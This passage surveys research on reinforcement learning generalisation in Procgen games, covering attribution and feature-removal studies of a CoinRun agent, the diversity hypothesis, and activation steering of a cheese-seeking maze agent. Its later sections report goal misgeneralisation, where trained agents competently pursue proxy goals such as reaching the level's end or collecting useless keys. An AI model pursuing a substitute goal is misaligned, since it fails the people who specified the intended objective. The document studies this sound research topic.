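Procgen is still a standard test, and new designs continue to raise scores on unseen levels. *Impoola* (2025) adds a step to the IMPALA network that averages its features across the image. At the easy setting, this made little difference on training levels but helped on new ones. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) reports gains from using higher-resolution images. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalises complexity in the policy network, which improved results in all four games tested.

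A score on new levels is easier to judge next to the score of random play. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, which gives 10 points for a solved level and nothing otherwise, agents averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels and 3.00 on new ones. Random play scored 3.15 on the new levels, so there was no sign that any of the agents' skill had carried over. The longer training run raised the training score without a measurable gain on new levels, where agents with a shorter run had scored 2.88. The longer run also used more copies of the game at once, so training time was not the only difference.

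Keshari also found that scores depend on how the agent picks its actions. In Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled from their action probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 that random play scored. One likely reason is that they got stuck repeating a failing move, as the clothing agent did, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. Of twelve published Procgen codebases, eleven test on new levels. All eleven sample the actions of agents like these, nine of them without an explicit setting.

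Most of these agents trained for 8 million steps instead of the standard 25 million, and their CoinRun scores were clearly below the published ones. Still, measuring random play takes only minutes, and a gap is hard to interpret without a random-play score.

### Predicting the result from the weights

Researchers could skip some of this testing if they could predict from an agent's weights how well it would cope with new levels. Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained 3,000 small agents on 20 CoinRun levels each and scored them on 500 others. They then trained a separate network to predict those scores from simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their variance. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.568 in CoinRun and 0.885 in Minigrid, a simpler maze game. A predictor given the weights themselves did better in Minigrid, at 0.941,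 but worse in CoinRun, at 0.423.

A correlation of 0.568 accounts for about a third of the variation between agents. It is also unclear what the predictor detects, because Moulin and colleagues predicted the score on new levels rather than the gap between training and new levels. Their CoinRun agents had trained for only 150,000 steps, and some had probably just learned more than others, which would raise their scores on both old and new levels. The statistics also don't show which coins, walls or enemies an agent responds to.

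The predictor may still be useful in training. When the researchers added its estimate to PPO's objective, 30 agents scored higher on average on new levels than with ordinary PPO. This held throughout training in both games.

### Adjusting the reward

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead. Their simulated robots trained under a single set of physical conditions. An outer program tried many small adjustments to the reward and kept those that produced the best scores in 25 other environments, where quantities such as mass, friction or gravity were different. The robots never trained in those 25 environments, and the final test used 100 more.

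On the one-legged Hopper, the adjusted reward raised the average test score from 622 with plain PPO to 1,674, while training directly on all 26 environments gave 1,260. On HalfCheetah, the adjusted reward raised the score from 2,563 to 3,992, but direct training reached 4,956. The extra environments helped both robots, whether the robots practised in them or the program only used the scores from them.

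The method's search could take about 490 million steps after an initial 30 million, while plain PPO got only the 30 million. The search also picks the best of 60 trained policies in every round, which could raise scores even if the adjusted rewards had no effect. Usaratniwart and colleagues propose to check this by running the same search with the reward unchanged.

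## CoinRun: reading the features of a trained network

Scores on new levels measure how well a CoinRun agent copes with them, but not what its network has learned to detect. To find that out, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined one agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it with PPO for about two billion steps, generating a new level for each game, and by the end it failed fewer than 1 level in 100. Its network, whose layers were counted earlier, has about 360,000 weights and no memory, so the agent chooses each move from a single picture. Two small squares in the corner of the picture show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey.

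The researchers focused on the value function. The only reward in CoinRun comes from reaching the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will reach the coin, with a small discount for time. They wanted to know which objects on the screen raise or lower this estimate.

### Dividing up the value estimate

They started from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Layer 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers, has 32 channels of 32 by 32 positions, so each picture produces 32,768 numbers there. If $A(x)$ denotes these numbers for a picture $x$, and $F$ denotes the rest of the network's computation of the value, then $V(x) = F(A(x))$.

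A simple way to credit each number is to multiply it by how fast the value changes when that number changes slightly (the value's sensitivity to it). This goes wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose a coin channel raises the value by 0.1 as its activity goes from 0 to 1, and has no further effect above 1. If the activity is 4, the sensitivity is zero and the channel gets no credit, even though the value would be 0.1 lower if the activity were 0.

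The method of integrated gradients avoids this by raising all the activities together from zero to their actual levels and averaging the sensitivity along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_k = A_k(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the sensitivity is 0.1 for the first quarter of the way and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.025. Multiplying this average by the activity of 4 gives the coin's credit of 0.1.

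The attributions also add up to the change in value. When $\alpha$ grows by a tiny amount $d\alpha$, each activity grows by $A_k(x)\,d\alpha$, and $F$ changes by the sum of these increases, each multiplied by its sensitivity. Adding up all the tiny changes from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the whole change in $F$:

$$\sum_k \text{attribution}_k = F(A(x)) - F(0)$$

Here $F(0)$ is the value estimate when all the layer's activations are zero, and it is similar in size to the average estimate. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news". The attributions would have the same total for any path from zero to $A(x)$, but their individual values depend on the path, and the straight line is one sensible choice.

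### From channels to named features

Nobody can read 32,768 attributions for every frame, so the researchers condensed them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They took a few thousand frames and built a table $M$ with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

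$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each combination at each position. If channel 5 were always twice as high as channel 9, one combination with weights 2 and 1 could represent both. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts and stacked the two as separate rows.

Most recipes consisted almost entirely of one channel, so in this layer the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most. This result fits Cammarata's later view that single units are often readable, though the evidence comes from one layer of one small network. The researchers also tried factorising the activities, but attributions gave more useful features, because a channel can respond strongly to something that barely affects the value.

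To name a feature, the researchers collected the image patches that activated it most strongly and described them by hand. Layer 2b had features for coins, for buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the character), for enemies moving left, and for the agent or an enemy moving right. Others responded to the ends of platforms or the corners of boxes. Some labels were uncertain, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The strongest examples can also fail to show everything a feature responds to. The researchers searched for the strongest example at each screen position separately and found that the coin feature also responds to one of the speed squares.

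### Explaining mistakes

With these labels, Hilton and colleagues could step through a game and see which objects were raising or lowering the value. They examined a few of the agent's failures and could usually tell what had gone wrong. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw as the agent jumped. With no memory of the saw, the agent drifted too far right in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land moved out of view. These are selected examples, and the lack of memory would have been a reasonable guess without attributions.

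The labels were more informative about errors in the value estimate. The researchers looked for steps where an action had turned out much better or worse than the value function predicted, and found two false detections. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature and raised the estimate from 95% to 98%. In another frame, the gray-blue agent, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

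Attributions can also have the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when two things usually appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the end of the level should raise the value estimate by 2, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, but in the second case, someone reading the attributions might conclude that walls are dangerous.

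### Removing a feature from the weights

A label such as "buzzsaw" predicts that an agent without the feature will run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. The researchers tested this by editing the next layer's weights so that it ignored the feature. Let $v$ be the feature's recipe, and let $w$ be the 32 weights that a filter in the next layer applies to the channels at one position. The edit replaces $w$ with

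$$w' = w - \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

If the layer's activity is $c$ times $v$, the filter received $c\,(v \cdot w)$ before the edit and receives $c\,(v \cdot w) - c\,(v \cdot w) = 0$ after it. Activity in directions perpendicular to $v$ has the same effect as before. When $v$ consists of a single channel, the edit sets that channel's outgoing weights to zero, which are 800 of the next layer's 25,600 weights.

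They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that ended in failure, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
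| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common but left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. General damage to the network would have raised those too. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, but this may be because enemies can turn round, so an agent that misses one moving left can hit it after it turns.

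This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it. It also shows that the policy uses the feature. The researchers had found the feature through its effect on the value estimate, and the network could have used different information to choose moves.

The last row of the table shows how much the explanation leaves out. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised this failure rate only about 39% as much, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure to find and remove these other ways increased that 39% to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. Editing a network based on the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can no longer detect something. The edits only made the agent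 worse, and Hilton and colleagues left open whether similar edits could improve it.

### Why the other layers were harder

All of these results come from layer 2b. Earlier layers seemed mostly to store particular arrangements of colour that help identify the game's few visual patterns. Later layers responded to mixtures of object combinations that the researchers found hard to decipher.

Part of the reason is the network's design. The researchers had simplified the IMPALA network to make it easier to interpret. The change that seemed to matter most was using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. This concentrated the object features in one layer, whereas the deeper design spread them over several and mixed them with less interpretable ones.

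They had also hoped to use feature visualisation, a popular method that starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit more active. In networks that classify photographs, this produces recognisable textures and object parts. In the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. Shifting the image between adjustments, penalising extreme colours and changing the target made no visible difference. Retraining the agent with randomly generated characters and objects or with noisy images made no visible difference either.

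Hilton and colleagues think this happens because CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognise a saw by a few characteristic pixels, since nothing else in the game looks like that. This works on game images, but images built from noise can contain those pixels without looking like a saw. The low demand for visual skill would also explain why attribution was so concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total.

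Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found the same problem after training two larger networks to predict CoinRun's reward from two successive frames. The reward is 10 when the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks did well on ordinary test data, with squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But images optimised to raise the prediction looked almost random, and the predicted rewards for them averaged 700. For pure noise, predictions averaged 7 from one network and 40 from the other. When Filan edited real frames so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it, both networks predicted a reward near 0.

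These networks did not choose actions, so their features may differ from those of an agent that plays the game. Still, even after learning from nearly 10,000 varied games, they had no reliable feature for touching the coin. Low error on new frames from the same game is weak evidence that a network contains the concepts a person would use.

### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, but the small set of images used for them and the rules of the game stay fixed. The layer of the network that represents objects was also the one with interpretable features. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that networks usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if their training data vary enough at that level.

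The "only if" part assumes that people can recognise a feature only if it is fairly general. Training does not push an agent to learn general features if it can do well by overfitting to a few levels. The researchers intended the "if" part more loosely. They expected variety to be enough in most cases, though it cannot produce a readable feature for something irrelevant to the task.

They tested the idea by training agents on fixed sets of levels. With only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps remained, and the features responded mainly to background objects that have no effect on the game. They then trained two networks for each of seven set sizes. For each network, two researchers rated eight features without being told how many levels it had been trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the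 same objects and if its effect on the value made sense.

The table gives the percentage of unseen levels completed, averaged over both networks, and the percentage of features that each rater judged readable. All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Network 1, rater 1 | Network 1, rater 2 | Network 2, rater 1 | Network 2, rater 2 | Mean readable |
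|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 22.5 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 21.3 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 45.0 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 70.0 to 91.3 | see left | 96.3 | 77.5 | 83.8 |

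For network 1 with 100,000 levels, rater 1 judged 91.3% of the features readable and rater 2 judged 70.0%.

Between the smallest and largest training sets, completion of unseen levels rose from 63% to 99% and the readable share rose from 20% to 84%. The readable share fell between 100 and 1,000 levels, however, even though performance on unseen levels was already improving. That fall depends heavily on one rating of 52.5% at 100 levels, for a network that the other rater put at 8.8%. The other three ratings average 9% at 100 levels, and the same three average 15% at 1,000. At 10,000 levels, rater 1 gave network 1 a higher rating than rater 2 did, but gave network 2 a lower one. Most of the increase in the readable share came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, and it is large enough to be clear despite these disagreements.

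Hilton and colleagues point out two flaws in their own study. The raters could partly guess the number of levels, because the value estimate rises more smoothly in agents that have memorised their levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

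A feature that reliably detected one background object would be easy to describe, but the scoring rule would penalise it because the background shouldn't affect the value. Relying on the background also makes an agent fail on new levels, so some of the link between readability and generalisation may come from how the raters defined "readable".

### Few later tests

Direct tests in reinforcement learning are scarce, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with different numbers of levels. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, counted the CoinRun study as one of only two main attempts to reverse-engineer reinforcement learning agents. Later studies of agents in Procgen games have mostly addressed other questions. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five CoinRun agents,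 but trained them all on 10 levels. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found groups of game situations that human raters could mostly understand, but did not vary the number of levels.

The most relevant later agent played Heist, the Procgen game in which the player collects up to three coloured keys, always in the same order, and then a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a five-layer convolutional network modelled on the CoinRun network and trained on unlimited levels. The agent mastered the game. In its later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, rather than each object having its own channel. In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time.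 Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time.

So varied levels do not guarantee a separate channel for each object. But this is not a clear counterexample to the hypothesis, because the later layers of the CoinRun network were also hard to read, and the Heist network's first layer did have channels that specialised in particular keys. The researchers could also understand the Heist network's shared channels once they followed them through whole games.

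*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) provides some support from outside reinforcement learning for the reasoning behind "only if". The researchers trained tiny networks to compress lists of 10,000 features, few of them present at once, into two numbers and then reconstruct the lists. Networks with small training sets stored individual examples, arranged as the corners of a polygon, while those with large training sets stored five of the general features. With training sets of intermediate size, the arrangement was messy and harder to interpret. In a follow-up published with the study, Adam Jermyn found that networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times, which suggests that a network needs to see a feature in several combinations before learning it separately.

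Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no such benefit in a much larger study of image classifiers, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. In over 130,000 answers about nine networks, people were right about 80% of the time for each network, whether it had been trained on one million images or 400 million. But a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied in a way that matters for the task, and a million photographs may already be varied enough. The CoinRun curve also flattened after 30,000 levels.

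*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) used an intervention instead of human ratings. Li and Webb trained small language models on patterns of made-up words, such as ABA or ABB. After one complete example, the model had to finish a second one with different words. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two patterns, added it to the activity of a model reading one pattern, and checked whether the answer switched to the other. If it did, the model was using a general representation of the pattern.

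The answer almost never switched in models trained on 200 examples, and always switched in those trained on 100,000 or more. The models trained on 200 examples also failed on new ones, so this result alone can't show whether the difference came from the variety of the training examples or from success at the task. Another experiment comes closer to separating the two. When every word always had the same role in training, the models still scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but the intervention almost never worked. They had learned which words go where, a shortcut that fails when the roles are reversed. Without this bias in the training data, the intervention worked 98% of the time.

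This is better evidence than the CoinRun ratings that varied training can change what a network learns internally, although it concerns one known mechanism and not readability in general. It also counts against a strict "only if". Li and Webb found that models trained with vocabularies of just 50 or 100 words first solved the task without the general mechanism, but developed it when training continued long afterwards.

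## Agents that learned the wrong goal: the coin and the cheese

The coin in CoinRun is normally at the far right, so scores on new levels can't show whether an agent is heading for the coin or just heading right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels, far more than CoinRun agents need to close the generalisation gap, and then tested it with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

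This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. In a failure of skill, by contrast, the agent dies, gets stuck or wanders about. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it learned to follow a bot that did this correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly, even though it lost points for doing so and could observe the losses. It scored worse than it would have by acting at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

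Nobody had made a mistake in the reward, but the training levels never showed a difference between getting the coin and reaching the end.

### The definition in symbols

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent trained on reward $R$ now gets little of it but still acts capably and appears to be maximising a different reward, $R'$. In CoinRun, $R$ is given for collecting the coin, and $R'$ would be given for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

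To make "appears to be maximising" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. Either the path comes from something that pursues a reward function, or it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation covers many candidates, so they average over them:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

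Here $\eta$ is each candidate's probability before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test paths.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward was given for reaching one particular square, and a device's only input was the kind of square ahead of it. The goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that moved at random until they crossed a memorised route. But the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out in large environments. The claim about the coin therefore rests on watching the agent and testing it in altered levels.

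Shah and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include systems trained without reinforcement learning. Under their definition, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour there must fit a different task.

### How far did the agent ignore the coin?

A coin in a random place often lies in the agent's way, so even an agent that can't see coins will collect many of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time, so the agent's score doesn't show by itself that it was going for the coin.

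The difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance with so many levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may arise only because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so survives long enough to hit more coins by accident. When they watched the agent, it kept going past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

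A fairer test compares an agent that can see the coin with the same agent when the coin is invisible. Shah and colleagues ran this test on their own CoinRun agents, which had a memory and were trained with a different method. Over ten training runs, the agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, even though the coin had never moved in training. The coin may have weakly influenced that agent and not the others, since the networks and training methods differed.

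We can therefore learn only a limited amount from a feature's label. For example, we couldn't predict from the coin feature described in the previous section whether that agent would turn back for a coin it had passed.

### The policy and the value function learned different things

To check what their agent's value function had learned, Langosco and colleagues also averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

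So the value function had also learned a substitute for the coin, but a different one from the policy's. The researchers built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and fell once the agent passed it. The agent still walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the policy had matched the value function, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

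PPO uses the value function's predictions to train the policy, but the two did not have to agree during training because moving right always ended at the wall. Someone who studies only the value function could therefore correctly work out what it responds to and still be wrong about where the agent will go. Even if a value function has learned the right goal, the policy may not have.

### A yellow gem and too many keys

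In CoinRun, the agent's two possible goals are a position and an object. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Leaving out mazes where the route to the gem ran through the red line, the agent followed colour and went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

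Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the training reward fits "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines". However, when Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on objects with four shapes and three colours in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted the agents most strongly, and the colour black least. The different result could be due to their different network or images.

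In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

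The agent had learned to pursue keys even though they earned no reward themselves, probably because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, and picking up a key usually led to opening a chest. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem with shields. Their agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and a shield destroyed one monster. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

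### How much variety is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the CoinRun coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. The original 100,000 layouts had varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. This partly fits the diversity hypothesis, since variety at one level of description seems to do little to help an agent learn a distinction at another.

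The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region near the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built simplified versions of these tasks. In the corner-cheese task and another with keys and chests, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until it conflicted with the intended one in about 10% of levels. In a third task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

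They also give a reason why adding a few levels where the intended goal and its substitute conflict may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training never reaches a perfect score anyway, so it may stop while the agent still pursues the substitute.

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, where $V$ is the average return:

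$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that runs to an empty corner earns a reward of 0. If the best policy would have earned 0.9 in that maze, the agent's regret is 0.9, and the maze goes back into training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its average return on any later mixture of the same levels is within that margin of the best possible.

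Real training methods only approximate this. Still, with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods the researchers tried worked when 1% of levels were conflicting. The strongest method worked in every task at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But it required the best possible return for each level, which the researchers could calculate only because the mazes were simple. When the program had to estimate that return from the agent's own past scores, the method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. The agent seldom scored well by chance in conflicting levels, so the estimates understated its failures.

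Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to repair the agent after training. Their program collected frames from 50 new levels without any rewards and produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training. A person then chose between two pictures, one typical of each function. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a clear improvement on 59.13%. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though the paper's title describes the method as a solution. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to test elsewhere.

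### Inside a network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, about ten times as many parameters as the CoinRun network in the previous section. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

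They wanted to know whether the choice was predictable, so they ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its old region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) was right 82.4% of the time when it used three measurements:

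- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The last is odd, because walls block the straight line, and only the number of steps should matter to an agent taking the shortest route. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the agent when it looks close. The evidence is fairly weak. Dropping the straight-line distance from the model lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%, while dropping the distance to the corner lowers it to 75.9%. The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks, including this one, that were trained with the cheese in different regions. The straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the reverse effect in another.

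A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions. The researchers looked at pictures of its activity and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese lay. This was only a correlation, so they tested it by recording the 11 channels while the network processed one maze and substituting those values while it processed another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

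Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the values came from mazes with the cheese in the same place, the action changed in 11% of cases. So the channels carry the position of the cheese to the policy, but they must also carry something else, or the 11% would be close to zero.

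Mini and colleagues also ran a control with other channels. For each of 30 mazes, they measured how much a swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference only in the first row, as it should. But on this measure, more than two thirds of the effect of swapping the cheese channels remains even when the cheese has not moved. The researchers concede that the numbers are weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely right. They suspect that the channels they picked have a large influence on the agent's actions in general.

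### Steering by changing one number

If the policy uses these channels to locate the cheese, editing them should send the agent somewhere else. Mini and colleagues changed just one of the layer's 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. In channel 55, one of the 11, they set the activation at the position matching their chosen target to +5.5. In many mazes the agent ignored the real cheese and went towards the target. In others it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer it to.

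To compare edits, they scored each target by the probabilities of the actions on the direct route to it, averaged so that long routes aren't at a disadvantage:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the right action at step $i$. The score is not the chance of reaching the target. If the probabilities on a four-step route are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.62, but the agent follows the route without a detour only about 15% of the time. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all targets. Editing all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695.

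Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese, outside the 11 channels. That is likely, but the comparison can't prove it, because some of the gap may come from the crudeness of the edit. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity in each channel, while the edit changes one value per channel to a strength that the researchers tuned by hand.

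They also steered the agent with differences between two runs of the network. They recorded the layer's activity in a maze with the cheese and subtracted its activity in the same maze without the cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

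The cheese vector seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location, so that subtracting it leaves the policy without a target. In most mazes the researchers examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector from one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did not strengthen the agent's pursuit of cheese, as would be expected if it encoded a desire for cheese.

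A newer method, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), starts from a desired behaviour, such as using one of two routes to a goal, and calculates which changes to the activations would make that behaviour more likely. It doesn't rely on a contrast between two situations, so it might avoid the guesswork about what a difference vector means. But it also explains less, because an edit that works need not correspond to anything the network normally represents.

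### Is "goal" the right word?

The evidence may not require attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent. Always moving right while avoiding obstacles is close to a fixed habit, and the crude program of Armstrong and colleagues collected nearly as many coins without aiming at anything. Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" even more loosely. They showed Gopher, a language model, ten worked sums with two unknowns each, in which the model first asked for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They say its mistaken goal was to ask at least one question before answering, though many people would call that a habit too. Their definition allows this because it doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or have desires.

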